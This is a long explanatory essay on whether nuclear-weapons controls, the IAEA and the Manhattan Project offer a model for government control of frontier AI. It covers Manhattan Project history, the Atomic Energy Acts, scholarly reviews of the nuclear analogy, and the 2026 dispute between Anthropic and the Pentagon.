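# Why nuclear weapons differ from AI as objects of government control: verifiability, physical footprint and the Manhattan Project model

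## What is being controlled: a nuclear weapon and an AI model

People who ask how governments might control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often look to nuclear weapons as a precedent. Governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves, kept control of the key materials, and later agreed on limits that inspectors could check. Private companies develop most AI, using chips that also have ordinary commercial uses, and the resulting model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Several heads of AI companies and the Secretary-General of the United Nations have nonetheless called for an AI version of the agency that inspects nuclear plants. How well nuclear controls would work for AI depends a good deal on how bombs and AI models are made.

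### How a bomb comes about

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission. The nucleus of a heavy atom absorbs a neutron, splits, and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. With enough of the right material packed closely together, this chain reaction grows so fast that the whole explosion takes about a millionth of a second. The two kinds of atom that matter for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. "Fissile material" here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

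Natural uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A bomb-maker therefore has to either enrich the uranium to raise the share of uranium-235 or irradiate it in a reactor to produce plutonium.

One way to produce material for a nuclear weapon is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about one per cent. The usual method is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which are tall, fast-rotating cylinders. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle, which is very slightly richer in uranium-235, passes on to the next machine. Each centrifuge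 enriches the gas only a little, so plants link thousands of them. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapons need about 90 per cent.

The other route makes plutonium in a reactor. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and decays over several days into plutonium-239. Operators then remove the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Because the used fuel is dangerously radioactive, they have to dissolve it behind heavy shielding.

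A nuclear bomb requires only a small amount of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, calls the amount that might be enough for one bomb a "significant quantity". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Most of the effort in building a bomb goes into getting those kilograms of fissile material. The simplest design, the gun type, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Its designers were so confident in it that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. Plutonium needs a harder design, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides at once, and the United States tested that one before using it. Even so, more than four-fifths of the money for the Manhattan Project, the wartime US bomb programme, went to the two sites that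 made fissile material, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Centrifuges have since made enrichment much cheaper, but a state still can't build a bomb without fissile material, even if it has a good design.

### How a frontier model comes about

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text or images as numbers, combines them with a huge set of stored numbers called weights, and outputs a prediction, such as the next fragment of a sentence. Whoever has the file of weights can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

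The weights start out random, and a training run, the computation that produces a model from data, adjusts them. The software predicts the next fragment of some text, called a token, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training use examples of good answers, and tasks on which the software can score the model's attempts.

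Engineers measure computing power, or compute, by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). For the main stage of training a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights that take part in each prediction, and D the number of tokens. With a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens, C comes to about 10^26 operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a standard unit for comparing AI chips (hence "H100-equivalent"), can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. The run would therefore occupy 30,000 H100s for about three months. The chips have to exchange results constantly while they work, which is why developers usually pack them into data centres with fast cabling, a large power supply and cooling.

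Running a finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. It takes far less computation than training, about 2 × N operations per token for a model with N parameters. A few servers can run a copy of a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. Serving millions of customers also takes a great many chips, but the chips used for training can be reused for this. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

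Nuclear weapons and AI models both have an expensive production step that requires scarce equipment, which accounts for much of the comparison's appeal. They are less alike after that step. Fissile material goes into the bomb, and the next bomb needs more of it. The chips used to train a model stay in the data centre and can be used for other work, and copying the model costs almost nothing.

### Four ways to control a technology

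A government can own a dangerous technology, keep it secret, restrict what goes into it, or agree on limits with other governments and verify compliance. Governments have tried all four approaches on nuclear weapons, often several at once, but have less experience applying them to AI.

In the Manhattan Project model, the government controls a technology by owning it. One secret government programme pays for the technology, owns the plants and the product, and is the only customer. For AI, this has so far mostly been a proposal. In 2024, a US government commission pushed for an AI initiative in the style of the Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, lists this as one of several ideas borrowed from nuclear history.

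Attempts at secrecy began before the bomb existed, when the physicist Leó Szilárd pressed colleagues to keep their work on fission quiet. Katja Grace, in a case study that Hatz reviewed, judged that his attempt had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord, in another work Hatz reviewed, described how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos, so rival teams would never be far behind.

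The US government came close to this kind of control over AI in June 2026, though it withheld a product rather than an idea. An export-control order froze the AI company Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no set procedure. Its competitor OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, and the public got access some weeks later.

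Input controls target the expensive step. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries, coordinates rules on the sale of nuclear goods and of ordinary goods with nuclear uses. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, saw a parallel in export rules for AI, the best known being the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The parallel is limited because chips emit no detectable radiation, and because controlling chips does much less to restrict a model once its developer has released the weights. Hatz notes that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who argued for governing AI through computing hardware, conceded both points.

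Agreed limits are the most elaborately developed method of nuclear control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections. AI has no treaty of that kind, although there have been repeated calls for one.

### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known request for such an agency came from OpenAI, a company it would inspect. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. Above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely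 they deployed a model and how they secured it. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence. The three thought the scheme might be practicable because an authority could track compute and energy use, which are physical inputs to AI. They also raised the possibility of a joint project, closer to government ownership, that major governments would set up and existing efforts would join.

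The idea spread quickly. In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Shortly before the UK's AI summit that November, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for an equivalent of the IAEA and for an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to work on AI safety, according to International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Altman was still using the comparison in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" and that such a body would have to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*.

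They mostly point to the size of the danger. OpenAI's founders cited nuclear energy as the usual example of a technology whose risks are too grave for governments simply to react after the fact. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, made a similar argument at the UN Security Council in September 2026, calling on the international community to regulate AI as it had the atom. Comparable danger is a good reason to want inspectors, but it doesn't affect whether inspectors would find anything.

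Some of these people have since turned to other regulatory models. By July 2026 Hassabis was proposing a US-led standards body based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. If the tests proved sound, passing them could become a condition of entry to the US market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred an agency like the one that regulates American aviation, Axios reported. Altman asked at the Security Council for common testing standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). In November 2026 Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a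 framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and openness about near misses, but no inspectorate like the one for nuclear technology.

Any global agency would need the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the US government opposes the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global structure. President Trump had said the day before that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A US-led body of the sort Hassabis wants would avoid that obstacle but face another from China, whose ambassador warned the same meeting against cliques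 in technology and powers that seek "digital hegemony".

That quarrel has a nuclear precedent too. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz summarises, attribute the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. They expect rivals to see AI proposals that preserve one country's lead in the same way.

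### What researchers have made of the comparison

By 2025 there was enough of this scholarship to review. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for "artificial intelligence" paired with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", then checked the reference lists of the results. Hatz considered works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, and kept 43 after excluding those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or dealt with extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

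The studies fall into four problem areas. The first group examines how scientists and statesmen in the 1940s handled a technology that did not yet exist or had only just arrived. The second deals with rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters any state from a bid for AI dominance. The third group covers international institutions and agreements, and it discusses and criticizes the IAEA more than the others do. The fourth covers domestic safety regulation and draws more on nuclear power than on the bomb. These studies call for developers to show in advance that risks stay under a set limit, and they examine nuclear regulators, liability law and accident reporting.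 This group is also the most optimistic of the four.

The same differences come up again and again across the studies:

- AI is software, while nuclear technology is physical.
- AI progresses faster than institutions can respond.
- Private industry dominates AI, where states controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- Monitoring and verification are much harder for AI.
- Governments do not agree on the risks of AI as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

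Critics add that AI is a general-purpose technology, while a bomb is a weapon. Not all of these differences are treated as settled in the studies. Mauricio Baker examined how verification succeeded and failed in nuclear arms control. He argued that verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a scale inspectors have handled before, if the agreements focus on chips and the technical methods are ready in time.

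Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear history gives analysts terms, such as deterrence, for describing precisely how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Those differences also provide warnings, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The history also makes drastic proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing a whole technology to an international body.

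This is persuasive up to a point, but the test is easy to pass. The search included only authors who had already decided that the comparison was worth making. And if "this would not work for AI" counts as a useful result, it is hard to think of a result that would count against the comparison. Some of the reviewed authors are more cautious about drawing on history. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out that the nuclear age is a single case, and Ord points out that nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened.

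Hatz accepts that transferring a nuclear policy directly to AI would require the two technologies to be closely similar. An agency that inspected AI developers as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants would be such a transfer, so its advocates have to show that the differences on the list are smaller than they look, or that inspectors can work around them.

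## The Manhattan Project model: one state programme that owned everything

The IAEA inspects plants that others own. The United States, the first government to control nuclear weapons, used a more direct method from 1942 to 1946, when it owned the production plants, the fissile material they produced and the finished bombs. This Manhattan Project model has five parts: a single paying customer, state ownership, secrecy, a few closed sites, and a definite goal that would let the state stop once it was met. People who talk of a "Manhattan Project for AI" often mean something looser. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) defines it as a project that the US government starts, that pools private companies' chips and that costs a share of national income comparable to the original's. The paper leaves open how secret the project would be.

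### One funder and one customer

University scientists led the American work on the bomb until the middle of 1942, with money from a civilian research office under the engineer Vannevar Bush. They had four possible ways to make fissile material and could not tell which was best, according to the US Department of Energy's official history (2010). In May they recommended pushing all four towards full production. That meant building factories, so Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over construction, because the Corps knew how to build and the Army could keep the work secret. The Army called its new unit the Manhattan Engineer District, after its first headquarters in New York. In September it gave command of the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer whose earlier projects included building the Pentagon. President Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

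Groves spent money to save time. He dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and took the other three methods to full scale mostly without pilot plants, although everyone expected later research to change the designs. He paid for plants to make heavy water in case the graphite in the reactors proved unsuitable, but hardly used it. When the magnets at one enrichment plant needed more copper than the Army could get, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury as a substitute. A company that had to sell its product at a profit would have struggled to justify any of this, but Groves's only customer was the government he worked for, which cared far more about the date than the price.

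The Manhattan Project had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, converts this to $22 billion in 2008 dollars and calculates that the project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year. Stine dates that peak to 1946, which appears to be a mistake. According to monthly figures that a reader posted below the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), spending was highest in August 1944. The total for 1944 was $939 million, more than three times the total for 1946.

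Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the wartime cost at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, and adds that the B-29 bomber cost the country more than the bomb did. Adjusting for inflation alone understates the effort, because the economy has grown so much since. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4 per cent of GDP, the project's share in its peak year alone, would now be about $122 billion.

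### Three closed sites

Most of the $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945 went to three places. The figures in the table cover the same period and come from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013).

| Site | What it did | Cost to end of 1945 | Main operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriched uranium; ran a pilot reactor for plutonium | $1,188 million (63%) | Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide, University of Chicago |
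| Hanford, Washington | Made plutonium in reactors and extracted it | $390 million (21%) | DuPont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designed and built the bombs | $74 million (4%) | University of California |

The Army built three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. One used magnets to separate beams of lighter and heavier uranium atoms, another forced uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes, and the third used differences in temperature. None could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in time on its own, so Groves fed partly enriched uranium from one plant into another.

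Oak Ridge had too little spare land and electricity to add full-scale plutonium production, and it was uncomfortably close to Knoxville in case of an accident. Groves therefore put the reactors at Hanford. The government took the land under its war powers and told about 1,500 residents that it now owned their property, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. Three reactors there irradiated uranium slugs, which remote-controlled rail cars carried away for reprocessing.

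Los Alamos was much smaller, with a couple of thousand people at most. Groves had planned to run it as a military laboratory, but its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to recruit physicists who objected to serving as officers. Robert Bacher joined on the understanding that he would resign as soon as the Army militarised the laboratory. Groves agreed to leave it civilian for the first year and never militarised it.

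By Wellerstein's count, the whole project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set up its new district. Many more worked on it over time because turnover was high. About a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, and contractors across the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people worked on the bomb before the end of the war. He counts every hire as a different person, which he concedes may be wrong, but even a much lower total would be large for a secret project.

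### The companies that ran the plants

Most of these people worked for private companies. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, and the chemical company Tennessee Eastman ran it. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. Westinghouse, General Electric and others made the equipment. DuPont, the largest chemical company involved, had perhaps the hardest job. It took on designing, building and operating Hanford before any reactor had produced a visible quantity of plutonium.

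DuPont did not want the job of producing plutonium. Its managers told Groves that mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* recounts that DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, later compared the request to being asked for perpetual motion. The company was also wary because critics had accused it after the First World War of profiteering from gunpowder. It gave in when Groves said that the President wanted the project to go ahead, and set its fee at one dollar above costs. It promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war and offered the government all its patents.

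In return DuPont got a good deal of power and protection. It insisted on full charge of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge. It then asked the University of Chicago to run the pilot plant there, and the university's physicists, who had invented the process, complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary. The government accepted all responsibility for the unusual hazards of the work, and Roosevelt initialled a letter about it, as Groves recalled in a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. At Hanford, DuPont recommended the equipment, the University of Chicago agreed to it, and the government accepted it, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943).

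The state controlled the project through ownership and command, while companies supplied the labour and even the engineering. In January 1943, Groves ordered the contractors for the magnet plant to have the first unit running by July, although its designers were still changing it. They missed the date by months. The government owned what the companies built, was the only buyer of what they made, and claimed what they invented.

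Patents were an odd tool for a secret project, since a patent is normally a public document. *Patenting the bomb* describes their use as an improvised attempt at legal control, in which the government secretly sought a monopoly on inventions for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. A presidential directive ordered the effort, according to the Manhattan District's history of its patent work. The project's lawyers wrote a clause assigning invention rights to the government into every new contract and began renegotiating the old ones. Wellerstein found that by the end of 1946 they had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved patent applications for about 2,100.

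But a patent does not transfer everything a company knows. Wellerstein argues that the hardest parts of the bomb were chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how, and company engineers held much of that knowledge in their heads. When the government wanted a plant for the hydrogen bomb in 1950, it went back to DuPont, which had promised to leave the bomb business and had stayed out for about five years. The company agreed to do the work for one dollar, on the same terms as before, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

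### Whom the secrecy kept out

Groves's staff wanted to deny the enemy information and preserve surprise, and they seem to have done both against Germany and Japan. They also kept the secret from most of their own workforce, and many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

Congress knew little more. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking about the project or visiting its sites. Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and it cost five times that. In February 1944, Stine writes, congressional leaders gave the War Department what was in effect a blank cheque. An essay from the Federation of American Scientists, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, says officials told a few politicians about the project so that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

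Opinions differ on whether this was a strength. The Department of Energy calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves decide quickly without worrying about ordinary politics. The Federation's essay criticises the same freedom for hiding the overruns and letting the project's purpose drift. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in work that Hatz reviews, think secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust needed to cooperate with others. The arrangement worked very well for building one thing fast, but it left almost nobody in a position to ask whether the government should still be building it.

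The project's security measures did not prevent leaks or Soviet espionage. The official history, which the government declassified decades later, counts more than 1,500 leaks during the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Klaus Fuchs and other agents had been sending Soviet intelligence information about the bomb work since the summer of 1942, before Groves took command. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin replied casually that he hoped it would be put to good use against Japan. The first Soviet bomb, in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American one.

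The time the spies saved is harder to estimate. In September 1944 Bush and his deputy, James Conant, advised the Secretary of War that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They did not know about Fuchs, but they thought a free country could not keep such a secret for long. The Soviet test came four years after the first American one, so their forecast was about right. The Soviet Union also had to build its own industry, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that this took about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American project hired.

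The United States gave away some of the secret itself. Six days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a general technical account of the project. It focused on the physics, which physicists elsewhere knew or could work out, and left out most of the industrial detail. Groves's censors evidently thought the details of the factories would be more useful to a rival than the theory.

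### A goal that kept moving

The Manhattan Project began with a clear goal. Stine contrasts the project, which only had to produce a bomb for the government, with later energy research, which had to serve several aims and satisfy private buyers. But of the five parts of the model, the defined end point fits the record worst. The scientists who first pressed for the work feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, but the project continued and the United States used its bombs against Japan.

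After Japan surrendered, Groves shut one of the enrichment plants and put part of another on standby. He kept all three Hanford reactors running and had Los Alamos build a stockpile. In July 1946 his people exploded two more bombs in the Pacific in front of invited journalists and foreign observers. By Wellerstein's figures, nearly three-quarters of the project's money had gone into building plants rather than running them. The government therefore ended the war with a large system for making bombs, but it had no law on who should own that system.

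### Government ownership becomes law

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the system to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. The Act made permanent most of what Groves had done under war powers.

Congress made the controls stricter the closer something was to a bomb. Private companies could mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell, receive or export more than trivial amounts of the mined ore. The commission had to own any plant able to make enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time, as well as all fissile material in the country, including any produced later. Laboratories and hospitals could hold some with permission, but the commission could not give any applicant enough to make a weapon. The commission itself could make bombs only with the President's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once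 a year.

Congress let private contractors keep running the commission's plants, provided that they accepted frequent inspection and did not subcontract without permission. The Act placed tighter limits on independent businesses, although its stated aims included "strengthening free competition in private enterprise". It abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and required inventors to report such discoveries to the commission. It also barred the commission from licensing any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. This more or less ruled out private nuclear power, because an ordinary power reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs.

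That position lasted eight years. *Public Law 703* (1954), a new Atomic Energy Act, let private companies build and own reactors under licences and construction permits. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until 1964, when Congress let companies own the enriched uranium in their reactors. The 1954 Act left the rules on who could make and hold weapons substantially unchanged, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, though in practice the armed forces soon had custody of most of the stockpile.

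By the mid-1960s, therefore, a power company could own a reactor and the material inside it, while the government controlled both through licences. This was tolerable partly because power-reactor fuel is enriched to only a few per cent, far below the level needed for a bomb. The government kept the more dangerous steps in its own plants for much longer. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* lists Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos among the sites that still have federally owned property.

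### "Born secret" and the *Progressive* case

The 1946 Act also covered knowledge, and Congress went further than Groves could have. Government documents normally become secret only when an official classifies them, but the Act made nuclear data secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except data the commission had decided was safe to publish.

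Information of this kind is therefore secret from the moment it exists. At least on the government's reading, this includes an idea that a private citizen works out alone from library books. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret", a phrase that does not appear in the Act. Someone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could face death, if the jury recommended it. Someone who passed it on without that intent, but with reason to believe it would injure the country or help a foreign one, could get ten years in prison. The 1954 Act kept restricted data as a category, with its own list of offences.

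For 25 years nobody seriously tested how far this reached. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without ever having access to secret documents. The government asked a federal court to stop the article, arguing that it contained restricted data regardless of Morland's sources.

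In March the judge, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction. American courts almost never forbid a publication in advance, because the constitution protects the press. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe an important right, but that wrongly letting it publish would be worse because it might help bring about a nuclear war.

The magazine appealed, but the appeal court never ruled. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much the same information from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court has since decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. The injunction had bound one magazine for about six months but did not stop Hansen, whom the court had not known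 about.

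## Private AI companies and the state: would a government take over?

In the *Progressive* case, the government was defending a secret that came from its own laboratories. With AI, private companies own the leading models, pay for the data centres and employ most of the people who know how to train such systems. A government that wanted to develop AI on the Manhattan Project model would first have to take the technology from those companies.

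### Who pays for frontier AI

Daniel Poneman, a former deputy head of the US Department of Energy, wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that it was already too late for governments to monopolise AI, because the main actors, intellectual property and investment were all in the private sector.

That is still true in late 2026. The strongest American models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google can fund its models from advertising revenue, while the other two have raised money from investors, including technology companies that rent them chips. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Some of that money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but either figure is well above the $122 billion that Berg and Ho gave as the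 modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year. The government is a small customer. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025 was worth $200 million (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), a thousandth of Amazon's forecast spending.

The historian Adam Tooze thinks AI differs from the bomb mainly in how it is funded. His Financial Times column, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), traces AI to the search engines and advertising algorithms of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when research budgets were moving from the state to business. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and have since turned to Wall Street. Private firms also profited from nuclear weapons, but from public money that Congress could have cut off. Tooze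 cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and notes that much of it went to contractors who worked to keep the spending going.

China's leading AI developers are also mostly companies. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and a hedge fund called High-Flyer founded and financed DeepSeek. The Chinese state can influence such firms without taking them over. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 per cent stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a large AI developer, and received one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. This kind of access gives a government less reason to nationalise a company.

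### Plans that borrow the Manhattan Project's name

American public bodies have invoked the Manhattan Project for AI several times since 2024, but none of their plans would have made the government the owner of a frontier model.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons quotes the phrase in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The commission wanted long-term government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have left the companies in private hands.

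The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, during a visit to the national laboratory at Oak Ridge, where Groves's contractors had enriched uranium. He made the comparison again in July and linked it to reviving nuclear power to supply the electricity, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. The phrase was a slogan for policies on energy and data centres, and no new organisation was created.

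President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the White House compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order told the Department of Energy to build a platform that connects its supercomputers and scientific data to AI models for research in fields such as fusion and materials. Companies participate as partners. The order provided no new money, which only Congress can appropriate.

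Critics of the comparison concentrated on ownership. CAFE's *Is America really at war over AI* pointed out that, unlike the wartime project, the Genesis Mission builds a platform with private partners, on commercial terms that officials had not yet settled. A commentary in the South China Morning Post argued that the American state had gone from owner to "mere tenant". That is a little unfair, since the department owns the supercomputers and much of the data. Another commentary, in China-US Focus, described the mission as a way to pay for slow basic research that companies avoid. On that reading, the government is doing almost the opposite of taking the companies over.

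### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The nearest thing to a test of state power over an AI company began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's preferred title for the Secretary of Defense), told his department to add "any lawful use" terms to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the account in a later court opinion.

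Amodei justified the limit on autonomous weapons by saying that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government, he said, can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to force the company to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. The analyst Ben Thompson reprints the statement in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*.

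On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres it needs. Late the same day, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. The military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran the next day (WBUR, 2026). In March the department issued the formal designation and gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

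The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the measures before her were illegal (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms, but it could not punish the company by telling contractors to drop unrelated business with it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. That lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

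Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

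### Thompson's argument that the state will win

Thompson wrote in the first days of March 2026, before any court had ruled, and his argument does not depend on who was right about the contract. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI will shift power between states as nuclear weapons did. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has the bomb. Amodei himself had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison at face value.
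2. No state will tolerate power of that kind in independent private hands. Law finally rests on force, and if a company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every reason to destroy it.
3. Anthropic must therefore leave decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the President. If it does not, the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei.

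He concedes that present models do not rival the US military. The argument is about future AI, and Amodei has insisted as strongly as anyone that AI will become that powerful.

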